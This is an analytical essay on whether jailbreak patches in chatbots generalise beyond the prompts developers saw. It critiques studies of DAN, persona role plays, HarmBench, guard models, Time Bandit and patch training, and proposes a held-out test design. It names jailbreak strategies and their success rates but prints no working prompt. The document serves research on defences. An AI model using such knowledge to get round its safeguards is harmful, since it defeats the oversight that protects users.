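The DAN jailbreak was widely posted online in 2023, so a model trained on later web pages has probably processed it as ordinary text, along with people's comments about it. That teaches a model what DAN is, but not to refuse it. Refusal training pairs prompts with refusals. For the prompts, a developer could use the original DAN, hundreds of imitations, or only plain harmful requests with no jailbreak around them.

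Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart by testing the model. One common test of whether a model trained on a text measures how predictable the text is to the model. This requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which chat apps don't show. Even with those probabilities, DAN would be predictable to any model trained on enough of the web, whether or not the developer had used it in refusal training. Asking the model to complete a famous jailbreak from memory has the same flaw, and the model may refuse. Asking it whether it trained on DAN doesn't settle the question either, because a model has no reliable record of its training examples.

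A model can learn something general from a training prompt rather than just memorise it, so even finding DAN in a leaked list of safety training data wouldn't prove that the patch was narrow. Someone would still have to test how far the patch generalised.

### Claude v1.3 and role play in 2023

Researchers have tried to infer from a model's pattern of refusals what its developer trained it on. The best-known case is Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced in April 2023. Wei and colleagues tested almost 30 jailbreaks on it, using 32 harmful requests. Four of the jailbreaks were role plays from Jailbreak Chat, edited to name Claude and Anthropic instead of ChatGPT and OpenAI. They reported that all the role plays failed, and that Claude refused even a harmless question placed inside them. But one combination of other methods worked on 84% of the requests, and every request got a harmful answer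 under at least one jailbreak. They concluded that targeted training is insufficient.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had targeted role play. Wei and colleagues cite two of the company's documents, a 2022 paper on attacking its models to find their weaknesses and a 2023 guide for programmers. Three of the role plays worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4 but on almost none with Claude. The timing is also compatible, because the researchers chose the site's top-ranked prompts as of 13 April, so the prompts were public at least five days before Anthropic announced the model.

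The results in the paper's appendix are more mixed than the summary suggests. One of the four role plays worked on Claude for 3 of the 32 requests. Claude answered the harmless question correctly in two of the role plays and failed it in the other two, AIM and Evil Confidant. It also failed the question under four jailbreaks that involved no role play, one of which obtained harmful answers to 38% of the requests. The researchers scored anything other than the right answer as a failure, so some of these failures may have been confusion rather than refusal.

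In the Evil Confidant role play, GPT-4 refused all 32 harmful requests but answered the harmless question, as expected of a model that recognises harmful requests. Claude did not answer even the harmless question, which fits better with a model that recognises the prompt or its style. In another role play, however, Claude refused all the harmful requests and answered the harmless question, as GPT-4 had in Evil Confidant. The tests used only one harmless question, which is too little evidence to settle what Claude had learned.

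Several other explanations would produce much the same pattern. Claude may have been more cautious about any request it could read plainly. Training against role play wouldn't explain why nine jailbreaks without any role play also never worked on it, including one that asked for an encyclopedia article and worked on half of the requests with GPT-4. The role plays also came from the top of a site where people mostly shared prompts for ChatGPT, so they may have suited Claude less well. And the researchers didn't run the same prompts on an earlier Claude, so nobody can tell from their data whether role play had ever worked well on it.

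Claude v1.3 resisted four role plays with different wording. If Anthropic did train it to refuse role play, that training would have covered a style of jailbreak, which is more than a single prompt, but failed to extend to other types. This is a more modest conclusion than that safety training fixes only the cases it has seen.

### Do newer models do better because they have seen the test?

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, raise the same problem as famous jailbreaks. The HarmBench requests came out in early 2024, so any later model may have trained on them. Xu and colleagues tried 13 attack methods on 200 HarmBench requests and found that some newer models were much harder to jailbreak. They then ran two experiments to test whether exposure to HarmBench was the reason.

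In one, they repeated the attacks with a new set of requests, chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. In the other, they deliberately trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench and compared them with o1-mini (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). All four are well behind current models, so the figures are useful here only as evidence about exposure.

| Average attack success rate over 13 methods | HarmBench | New requests |
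|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The newer models beat the older ones by 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new requests. Xu and colleagues took the small difference between these figures as a sign that the improvement was real. But training the older models on HarmBench lowered their attack success rates by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 on the new requests, an even smaller difference. The new requests alone therefore can't show whether a model has seen HarmBench.

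The researchers also argued that exposure alone didn't make the older models as robust as the newer ones. This argument is better, and the table supports it. The table gives weaker support to their conclusion that recent gains come primarily from better data, training and testing by attackers, because exposure alone reproduced more than two thirds of the newer models' advantage on HarmBench. Exposure could therefore have had a large effect if the newer models' developers used HarmBench, though the table doesn't show that they did.

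An apparent error in the printed results makes even this comparison doubtful. The 13 figures for the trained Qwen model on the new requests are identical to the 13 for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench, so one group of figures was almost certainly copied from the other. If the Qwen figures are wrong, only Mistral can be compared across the two sets of requests. The success rate of attacks on Mistral fell by 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new requests, so a new set of requests could reveal part of the effect of exposure after all. If the Mistral figures are wrong, only Qwen can be compared. The rate for Qwen fell by 20 points on HarmBench and 34 on the new requests, which would be strange because it would mean that training helped more with requests the model hadn't seen.

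Qwen2.5-7B is also a poor choice for a model with no prior exposure to HarmBench. Xu and colleagues list it among models released before the benchmark, but the technical report they cite for it is dated December 2024, after HarmBench came out. The model may already have been trained on HarmBench, in which case the experiment would have understated the effect of exposure.

The headline comparison leaves out most of the models that the researchers tested on the new requests. Across all nine, the newer models were harder to jailbreak than the older ones by an average of about 15 points on HarmBench, but only 6 points on the new requests. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, both counted as newer, were about as easy to jailbreak as the weakest older models. The smaller gap on the new requests might mean that some newer models had trained on HarmBench, but the results are too erratic to be confident. One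 method never worked on Qwen2.5-Max with HarmBench requests but worked with 74% of the new ones. Another worked on DeepSeek-V3 88.5% of the time with HarmBench requests and 12% of the time with the new ones. Nearly all the percentages for the new set are multiples of two, which suggests that it contained only about 50 requests.

Whichever set of figures is wrong, training on one list of harmful requests seems to have helped against a different list. That counts against the assumption that a model learns to refuse only the exact cases in its safety data. But the effect varied widely by type of attack. On HarmBench, after Qwen was trained, the success rate of a method that varies ready-made jailbreak templates fell from 87.5% to 6%, but the success rate of a method that uses another language model to develop the attack rose from 52% to 64%. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the trained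 models also began to refuse harmless questions, which would make the improvement less impressive.

The experiment also tests for exposure to HarmBench's harmful requests, while a patch history raises the question of exposure to a jailbreak such as DAN, a wrapper that a user can put around any request. The new set changed the requests but kept the same 13 attack methods, 12 of which the researchers date to 2023 or 2024. If developers had trained the newer models against those methods, the resistance would carry over to the new requests, and the test would not detect that training. In Chang and colleagues' exchange of safety data, described earlier, the choice of examples strongly affected which related jailbreaks worked, which suggests that this sort of exposure can matter.

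But a developer may not have dealt with a jailbreak even if it has been public for a long time. ReNeLLM, a 2023 method that disguises a harmful request as part of an ordinary task, still worked on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% with o1-mini.

### Public and private prompts for guard models

Guard models classify inputs, so their failures are evidence about filters, not refusal training. They are easier to study because several companies publish them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. Young suggests that the developers may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that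 the results can't prove it.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set rather than from exposure. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and most of the guards were better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones, so the public set was easier to score well on. The last two columns of this table show each guard's estimated accuracy on harmful prompts alone, which removes most of that advantage. The estimates assume that each guard was as accurate on the 10 new harmless prompts as on the public ones.

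| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | about 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point gap almost disappears. It missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets and scored better on the public set largely because it let the harmless ones through. Nemotron's gap shrinks from 41 points to about 30, and Qwen3Guard's remains very large. Granite had little accuracy to lose, since it flagged about half of the harmful prompts in either set and about a third of the harmless ones. Its drop of only 6.5 points is therefore weak evidence for Young's claim that it generalizes best.

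The remaining gaps could reflect memorisation, but the new prompts were also harder. Young framed many of them as requests from researchers or businesses and avoided openly harmful words, whereas many of the public prompts state the harm outright. One new prompt, a supplier's question about access to a database, could be innocent in another context. The guards misjudged 96.8% of the 28 prompts with a business framing. A guard trained on neither set would probably also do worse on the new prompts. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

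Young also gave Qwen3Guard seven different sets of instructions while keeping the user prompts the same. The guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it had learned general safety concepts. But a guard that had memorised the prompts would have been just as consistent, so this result isn't evidence against memorisation.

The results on the public jailbreaks don't fit a simple contamination explanation well. These jailbreaks included several hundred posted in 2022 and 2023, long before the study, and the guards let about 46% of those through on average. DAN-style role plays were also common among the prompts that at least seven of the ten guards misjudged. If the developers had trained on those jailbreaks, the training hadn't worked very well. Some may have been bare templates with no harmful request, though, which would leave a guard with nothing harmful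 to flag.

### When a detector fails a test it was not built for

Developers design some detectors to catch harmful subject matter and others to catch the wording of a jailbreak or an injected instruction. Neves and colleagues tested their detector, GuardNet, on 200 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Half of these requests are harmful and half are harmless, and none includes a jailbreak.

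A detector of jailbreak wording could score perfectly on one set of jailbreaks and flag nothing on JailbreakBench without having memorised any prompts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, would fall from 1 to 0. This drop would be evidence of memorisation only if both tests contained the kind of prompt the detector's developers built it to catch.

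One version of GuardNet had an F1 score of 0.87 on an in-house test of 50 prompts and 0.667 on the JailbreakBench requests. Contamination could explain part of the difference, because a language model wrote the in-house test and, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, may have reproduced well-known attacks. But a detector that flagged all 200 JailbreakBench requests would also score 0.667, since it would catch every harmful one and be right half the time. That version may therefore have been flagging nearly everything. The finished system, which combines three detectors, could do better than that. It would rate a harmful request from the set as riskier than a harmless one about 75% of the time.

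GuardNet's development gives some hints about what makes a patch narrow. The first version did well on its own training sources, but its F1 score was only 0.46 on a dataset it hadn't seen. Neves and colleagues later had to drop several datasets for licensing reasons, which lowered the score by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. They concluded that diverse examples mattered more than the amount of training. Their tests were small and informal, and GuardNet is a tiny filter compared with a chatbot. But if refusal training works similarly, a developer that trains on many types of jailbreak, including DAN, should get a broader patch than one that trains repeatedly on DAN alone.

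## Which attempts never enter the public record?

Outsiders can't see which jailbreaks a developer trained on, and they see only some of the jailbreaks that users try. People mostly post prompts that worked, and few retest old prompts months later. Judging patches from these posts risks survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from visible cases while ignoring those that dropped out.

Part of the bias comes from the definition of a patch history, which requires a variant. If a patch is so broad that users try to get round it and give up, nobody posts a variant and the patch has no history. Suppose a developer makes 20 patches. If users find variants for five of them, the record will contain five histories, and if they find variants for 19, it will contain 19. Every history ends in a variant in both cases, so someone who reads only the histories can't tell how many patches held.

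DAN is famous because people kept rewriting it, but most jailbreaks circulated for much less time. Shen and colleagues sorted their collection into 131 groups of similar prompts, about 91% of which contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups lasted 42 days on average and involved two user accounts, compared with 208 days and 24 accounts for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that users share a prompt and write variants of it once it proves effective, and that prompts that don't spread typically disappear. Patches may have permanently stopped some of the small groups, while others may never have worked well or been noticed.

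### How an unchanged model can seem patched

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT users, covering December 2022 to November 2025. Citing earlier social media research, they note that people often post about things that seem new or provoke strong feelings. Users therefore have more reason to post when an old jailbreak stops working than when it still works. They also have more reason to post about a new variant that works than one that fails, because they expect most new wordings to fail.

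That difference alone can produce the usual pattern of a patch followed by a variant. The figures in this table are made up.

| Prompt | True success rate | Successes that users post | Failures that users post | Successes as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, well-known jailbreak | 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| New variant | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 98% |
| Weaker new variant | 10% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 85% |

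The first two prompts work equally often, but it would look from the posts as if the developer had patched one and the other had got round the patch. The third row shows how an improvement can be hard to see in the posts. If a general gain in robustness cut the success rate of new variants from 50% to 10%, the share of posts reporting success would fall only from 98% to 85%.

Few people post often enough to correct the public record. The median user in Dai and colleagues' data posted once in three years, and 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection did so only once. Some corrections appear in the comments, where Shen and colleagues found that users often discuss whether a prompt works. But the researchers extracted prompts from the posts themselves, so their dataset doesn't include those discussions. Dai and colleagues left out posts with fewer than two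 comments as a simple spam filter, which would also have excluded any jailbreak that nobody answered.

### Which way the gaps push

Failed attempts are probably the largest group missing from the public record. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, more than 90% of attempts failed against even the weakest model. But other omissions make patches look more effective than they are.

| Missing from the record | Effect on a reader's conclusion |
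|---|---|
| Variants that failed | The patch looks narrower than it is |
| Fixes that came before anyone posted the jailbreak | Patches look narrower if these fixes were broad, because they left nothing to post |
| Working jailbreaks that people keep private or report only to the developer | The patch looks broader than it is |
| Old jailbreaks that never stopped working | The developer seems to have patched more than it did |
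| Old jailbreaks that started working again | The patch looks more lasting than it is |

Users have sometimes kept jailbreaks private. One group of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", began on Discord, a chat service where many communities admit only people with an invitation. Users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to reach a prompt-sharing website and 142 days to reach Reddit. Someone who dated this jailbreak from its first Reddit post would think it nearly five months newer than it was. If it had stopped working a week after that post, OpenAI would have appeared to respond within a week.

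Some of the strongest prompts also came from less visible places. Of the three less common jailbreaks that still worked well on GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot, two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. On the March 2023 snapshot, 16 of the 129 less common prompts worked more than 95% of the time, and only two of those 16 came from Reddit, which supplied about 30% of the whole collection. That is fewer than expected, but if the 129 prompts had the same mix of sources as the collection, chance would produce a result that low about one time in ten.

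Even this collection left out the most private jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found their Discord communities by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest. That method would have missed a small group of friends with a working jailbreak, or a researcher who reported one privately to OpenAI.

### Did later versions of DAN get better?

Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN on 40 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. Later versions succeeded more often, which looks like direct evidence that users kept ahead of OpenAI's patches. The last column of this table leaves out the two topics that OpenAI didn't seem to restrict, where every attempt succeeded whatever the prompt.

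| Version | Date given (2023) | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 attempts on restricted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February | 93 | 43 (29%) |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February | 196 | 146 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February | 197 | 147 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March | 200 | 150 (100%) |

Liu and colleagues explain that OpenAI had gradually noticed the older patterns and started to ban them, which forced users to adapt. That may be true, but the table doesn't show it, because the researchers tested all four versions in one round, after the last had come out, and report no earlier scores. A low score for DAN 5.0 in the spring could mean that it had become weaker since February or that it had never been very good.

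The table also shows less of a trend than it seems to. Nearly all the improvement came between DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0, and the three versions other than DAN 5.0 were almost perfect. Three of the four have the same date, although the press reported DAN 5.0 three weeks earlier. The shared date may be when someone added the prompts to Jailbreak Chat, the website where the researchers got all their jailbreaks. If so, nobody can use these dates to match a version of DAN to a change by OpenAI.

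Selection alone could produce such a table. Users adopted new versions because they worked on the model available at the time, which was much closer to the one Liu and colleagues tested than to the one the first DAN was used on. Suppose the model never changed and users never got better at writing prompts, so that each new version's success rate was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If users adopted a version only when it beat the best so far, the best success rate would average 50% after one version, 75% after three and 90% after nine. Success rates would rise from each adopted version to the next even if OpenAI had banned nothing.

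To decide between these explanations, someone needed to test DAN 5.0 when it first appeared, with the same questions and the same standard of success. If it had worked nearly every time in early February and less than half the time in the spring, the model or the system around it must have changed. That wouldn't prove a deliberate ban, since an unrelated update could have had the same effect. If it had already worked less than half the time in February, the table could be explained without a ban, and DAN 7.0 would just be a better prompt.

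Running DAN 9.0 on the February model would also have helped. A low score there and a perfect one in the spring would suggest that users had adapted the prompt to a changed model. But this test requires a saved copy of the old model, and the earliest GPT-3.5 snapshot that Shen and colleagues tested is dated 1 March 2023, after three of the four dates in the table.

Where Liu and colleagues ran their tests also raises a problem for the explanation that OpenAI banned older versions. They seem to have used OpenAI's API, since they describe its settings and what the tests cost. A filter that existed only on the ChatGPT website might have led users to write DAN 7.0, but it couldn't have lowered DAN 5.0's score in the API.

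Shen and colleagues found that the group of jailbreak prompts that appeared last was not necessarily more effective than earlier groups. Jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, but a prompt's length correlated only weakly with its success rate (0.156), and the correlation was not statistically significant. These results compare unrelated families of prompts, so they don't contradict the DAN table, but they do count against treating a longer or later prompt as a sign that the developer had blocked all simpler ones.

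### Fewer posts about jailbreaks

Dai and colleagues used software to find recurring topics in r/ChatGPT posts, then had a language model label each post. The share of posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% in March 2023 to 0.4% by November 2025, a statistically significant decline. The share about DAN or other personas fell from 2.0% to 0.3% over the same period, but that decline was not statistically significant.

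Dai and colleagues measured what people posted, not what worked, so the decline in jailbreak posts doesn't show that jailbreaks had mostly stopped working. They read a falling share of posts as a sign that users find a topic less novel or less exciting. Posts about programming, homework and songwriting also became much rarer, even though ChatGPT could still write code. Part of the decline in jailbreak posts may still be due to better resistance, since current models resist old persona prompts far better than GPT-3.5 did in early 2023.

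Users were still interested in the chatbot's restrictions. Posts about censorship and content policy made up 5.9% of all posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. If people still complained about refusals but no longer posted jailbreaks, they may have found that jailbreaks didn't work, or they may have been sharing them elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that they moved. Dai and colleagues mention that posts about particular uses of ChatGPT may have declined because users moved to specialised forums, though they don't apply this explanation to jailbreaks. One specialised forum for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues described it in 2023 and, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, over 229,000 by December 2025. It grew during the period when jailbreaks almost disappeared from the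 general forum, r/ChatGPT. But membership is a poor measure of activity, and on r/ChatGPT the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers.

Removals could also have contributed to the decline. Dai and colleagues excluded posts that users had deleted or that Reddit or its moderators had removed, so if moderators became stricter about jailbreaks after 2023, the share would have fallen even if users were posting as many as before. A count of removed posts by topic would show how much this mattered.

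### When the archive goes too

In December 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Visitors found a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. The ban came after the last month in Dai and colleagues' data, so it can't explain the decline they measured. But it limits what anyone can now check, because links to the forum's posts no longer lead to the prompts, the dates or the comments in which other users said whether a jailbreak had worked for them.

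Some of the material survives in copies. Shen and colleagues collected 225 jailbreaks from the forum up to November 2023 and released their dataset, and outside archives of Reddit may hold later posts. PiunikaWeb described displaced members gathering on Discord and moving prompts to decentralised platforms. These users have more reason to save prompts that work than threads of failed attempts, so their copies are more selective, and a ban can leave a record more biased than the one it removed.

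Other platforms have also made public posting riskier. PiunikaWeb reported that X's new terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, explicitly forbade jailbreaking, and that users who broke the terms could lose their accounts. If a user stops posting for that reason, the public record looks the same as if their jailbreak had stopped working.

The main source of public jailbreaks had changed once before. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from prompt-collection websites, especially FlowGPT. Jailbreaks reached these websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a history based on the websites would date many prompts too late. Anyone still following only Reddit and Discord would have seen fewer jailbreaks in the autumn of 2023, partly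 because people had begun to publish them elsewhere.

Several research teams took prompts from the site Jailbreak Chat. It stopped updating after May 2023, so its record ended before most known jailbreaks failed on GPT-3.5's November snapshot. Its votes reflect how well prompts worked on models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Successes that were not successes

Some entries in the public record are wrong. A model can drop its refusal and still give a useless answer, which an excited user may post as a working jailbreak. For instance, if Shen and colleagues asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the reply only explained what one is, they would have counted the attempt as a failure. Forum users have no agreed standard for success, and many can't tell whether technical instructions would work.

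Persona jailbreaks make this mistake especially easy. Prompts in one of the most widespread families from 2023 told ChatGPT to make up an answer if it didn't know one, so a reply may be fluent, confident and in character but false. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem with jailbreaks that disguise a question as a programming task. ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question. They also warn that some prompts led it to give incorrect or irrelevant information.

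In other cases the answer is real, but the jailbreak didn't cause it. In 2023, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers in 8 of 150 attempts on the six restricted topics when asked without a jailbreak. In a small pilot test of Meta's early LLaMA models, every jailbreak succeeded because the models had no restrictions to get around. A user who never asks the question without a jailbreak can't rule out either situation.

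Formal tests can also count failed jailbreaks as successes, even when they use trained judges. When Chang and colleagues checked their automated judge by hand, they lowered their estimate of the average success rate from 53% to 28%. If a controlled experiment can be that far off, a forum's list of working variants probably includes many that don't work. Each of these makes a patch look narrower than it was. If the original prompt was itself a false success, a later refusal makes it look as though a working jailbreak was patched.

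### Formal reports

A few jailbreaks are documented much better than they would be in a forum thread. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes notes on software flaws. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that exploited a 2024 model's confusion about historical periods. The note names the person who reported it, Dave Kuszmar, and gives the date OpenAI was notified, 16 December 2024. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row and published the note on 30 January 2025.

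For those 45 days, the public record contained no formal entry for a jailbreak that OpenAI knew about. If OpenAI had fixed it in the first week and Kuszmar had told nobody else, ordinary users would have seen neither the jailbreak nor the patch. Developers that receive reports privately may fix many jailbreaks this way. Outsiders can't count these fixes or learn how many variants each one stopped.

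The note also records that during CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a warning that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. A forum user could easily have misreported this. Someone who closed the window at the warning might have posted that OpenAI had blocked Time Bandit, while someone who tested the same version on the same day but waited for the answer would have posted that it still worked.

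The note gives little more detail about the patch than a forum post would. It says that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson's general statement about making models safer. Neither gives the date of the fix, the layer where OpenAI made it, or a success rate before and after. CERT/CC doesn't describe testing any variants after the fix. The vendor section still lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown". The note was last revised on the day it was published, so it can't show whether the fix lasted.

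Formal notes also have a selection bias. Somebody has to report a jailbreak, and the centre has to judge it worth publishing. A user who gets past a patch by changing a few words is unlikely to report the variant. A collection of such notes would therefore tend to show serious jailbreaks that a developer fixed once, with no record of later variants, and a reader could conclude that patches generalise well. On Reddit, people post the variants that work, so readers there would tend to reach the opposite conclusion about the same patches.

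## What test would separate a memorised patch from general robustness?

Even if every failed attempt were on record, outsiders wouldn't know what the developer had trained on. Researchers who make their own patches choose the training examples, so they can test the patched model on jailbreaks they left out. Three experiments of this kind show how far a patch can generalize and how a similar test might work on a commercial chatbot.

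### Experiments where the training set is known

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer could stop a type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six strategies, including role-play scenarios, coded messages and conversations that escalate gradually. For each strategy they made three sets of jailbreaks, with different harmful requests in each. The first set supplied the examples for the patch. The second tested the patch on the same strategy, and the third tested it on an altered version, such as a message in a different code. The chatbots they protected, including GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

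With one example of each strategy, the best of five patches cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on those strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. Another patch, which searched prompts for text patterns, also cut success on the same strategies more than 15-fold but lost far more of its effect on the altered versions.

Both patches started from the same examples. The researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each type of jailbreak, and the best patch gained the most from them. The imitations cut the share of attacks that got past it from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over both kinds of test. So we can't tell how narrow a developer's patch will be just from knowing that the developer saw a published jailbreak.

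None of the five patches changed the chatbot's weights, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about refusal training. The best patch retrained an input classifier. The benchmark also didn't test any strategy that was missing from the examples. Peng and colleagues found that the best patch hardly increased refusals of ordinary questions, but those questions weren't inside jailbreaks, so the classifier may have learned to block role-play scenarios of a familiar style, including harmless ones.

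In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) retrained the chatbot itself, teaching Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to reason in three steps before it answers. The model looks at a list of jailbreak strategies in its system prompt and picks the one that best fits the user's prompt. It then works out what the user really wants and checks that request against a safety policy. In one test, they removed three strategies from the training data, which took out 20.7% of the examples that used a strategy. They then retrained the model and attacked it with the missing strategies.

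| Strategy | Success on the original model | Trained with the strategy | Trained without it | Trained without it, then given it in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 38% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Role-based | 29% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Format-based | 44% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Training on other strategies removed about nine tenths of the successful jailbreaks, which is evidence against the claim that safety training fixes only the cases it includes. One of the strategies was a kind of role play, the type of jailbreak that patch histories mostly record. The remaining differences of a few points are too small to interpret without a large test set.

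However, the strategies may not have been entirely absent from training. Many of the training jailbreaks came from existing collections, and a language model assigned each of them a single strategy. A prompt that mixed role play with another strategy could have stayed in the data under the other strategy's label.

The system prompt also contributed to the full model's robustness. When Zhao and colleagues removed the strategy list and the safety policy from that prompt, without changing the weights, the model's rate of harmful answers on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.3% to 26.3%. The original model's rate was 78.4%. The full model had also become more cautious in general, answering 86.0% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 96.8% for the original.

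In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested models on new requests but kept the type of jailbreak the same. They trained three open models from 2025 on 100 harmful requests and tested them on another 100. Every request was set in a role-play or fictional scenario, and many of the scenarios came from Peng and colleagues' data.

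They compared two training methods. In the first, the model learns to answer a jailbreak with the refusal it gave to the plain request. In the second, called on-policy consistency training, the model writes its own reply to the jailbreak, and training shifts each word towards what the model would probably have written in reply to the plain request.

On a fixed set of test jailbreaks, the methods did about equally well. Success rates fell from between 32% and 38% to at most 4.1% with the first method and 1.1% with the second. The researchers then trained another language model to attack each defended model, and gave it up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests. With the first method, the attacker succeeded on 16.9% of requests for Qwen3-4B and 12.0% for Qwen3-8B. With the second, it succeeded on 0% and 1.2%. (The paper's text gives different figures for the first method, so these come from its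 results table.)

Repeated tries alone could explain the rise from 0% to 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, even if the attacker found no new kind of weakness. If each of 40 independent tries had a 0.46% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 16.9% of requests. A fixed test of 100 prompts, where each had the same chance of success, would show no successes 63% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is more informative, because the attacker had the same number of tries against both.

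The results for another of the models, gpt-oss-20b, show why such tests need harmless questions as well. With the first method, no attack on the model succeeded in either test, but its score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. A model that can barely answer anything is hard to jailbreak, so the failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness. The second method left gpt-oss-20b's maths score at 88.4% but cut Qwen3-8B's from 80.8% to 59.2%.

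### Four levels of "held out"

A held-out control is a comparable jailbreak that the developer is known not to have used in making the patch. For example, if a developer trained a model to refuse DAN using a fixed list of harmful requests, the control would be a comparable jailbreak known to be absent from that training. How much the control reveals depends on how much it differs from the jailbreaks used to make the patch.

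| Level | Test after a patch for DAN | What a refusal would show |
|---|---|---|
| New request | The same DAN text with a request that wasn't on the list | The patch isn't tied to particular requests |
| New wording | The same character and rules in different words | The patch isn't tied to the exact text |
| New persona | A different character, such as AIM | The patch covers at least some other persona jailbreaks |
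| New strategy | A jailbreak with no role play, such as a coded message | The patch extends beyond persona jailbreaks, or the model was already resistant |

Han and colleagues' fixed test changed the request, the wording and usually the scenario, but every prompt was still a role play. Peng and colleagues' altered versions are roughly comparable to a new persona. Only Zhao and colleagues removed whole strategies. The earlier comparison of HarmBench with a new set of harmful requests tested only the first level, because the attack methods stayed the same.

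Testers should change one thing at a time where they can. If someone rewords DAN and also switches to a milder request, and the model answers, either change might be the reason. Testers should also say which level they tested, because "unseen jailbreaks" could mean anything from a new question inside DAN to an unpublished attack.

### A design for commercial chatbots

Outsiders can't remove DAN from a company's training data and retrain its model. They can compare published jailbreaks with similar ones that the company has probably never seen. A test that combined the controls missing from patch histories would have seven steps:

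1. Choose an old snapshot and a new one, and record the model name that comes back with every response. Use the same system prompt and settings for both, and alternate between them during testing, so that a filter update partway through doesn't affect only one.
2. Collect published jailbreaks that worked on the old snapshot. Select them with one set of attempts and measure them with another, to avoid regression to the mean.
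3. Prepare unpublished jailbreaks of the same types, with similar lengths and similar success rates on the old snapshot. Include several levels of held-out control if there are enough prompts.
4. Ask the harmful requests without any jailbreak, to see whether the model has become more cautious about the requests themselves.
5. Put harmless questions inside both the published and the unpublished jailbreaks, as benign probes.
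6. Run every combination of prompt and request several times, with the same number of attempts on each snapshot.
7. Mix up the replies and give them to judges who don't know which snapshot or group of prompts produced them. Fix the definition of a success beforehand, and have people check a sample of any automated judge's decisions.

Blind scoring is hard because a reply in character may name the persona and so reveal which prompt produced it. Testers can remove such names before scoring, but they should keep the full replies so that anyone who doubts the judge can rescore both snapshots.

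### A worked example

Suppose the test gives these success rates:

| Jailbreaks | Old snapshot | New snapshot | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Unpublished | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The published jailbreaks declined by 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 more than the unpublished ones. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It uses the unpublished jailbreaks' decline as an estimate of how far the published ones would have declined if nobody had singled them out. On that estimate, a quarter of the published jailbreaks' decline would have happened anyway, and the other three quarters came from a change that specifically affected them.

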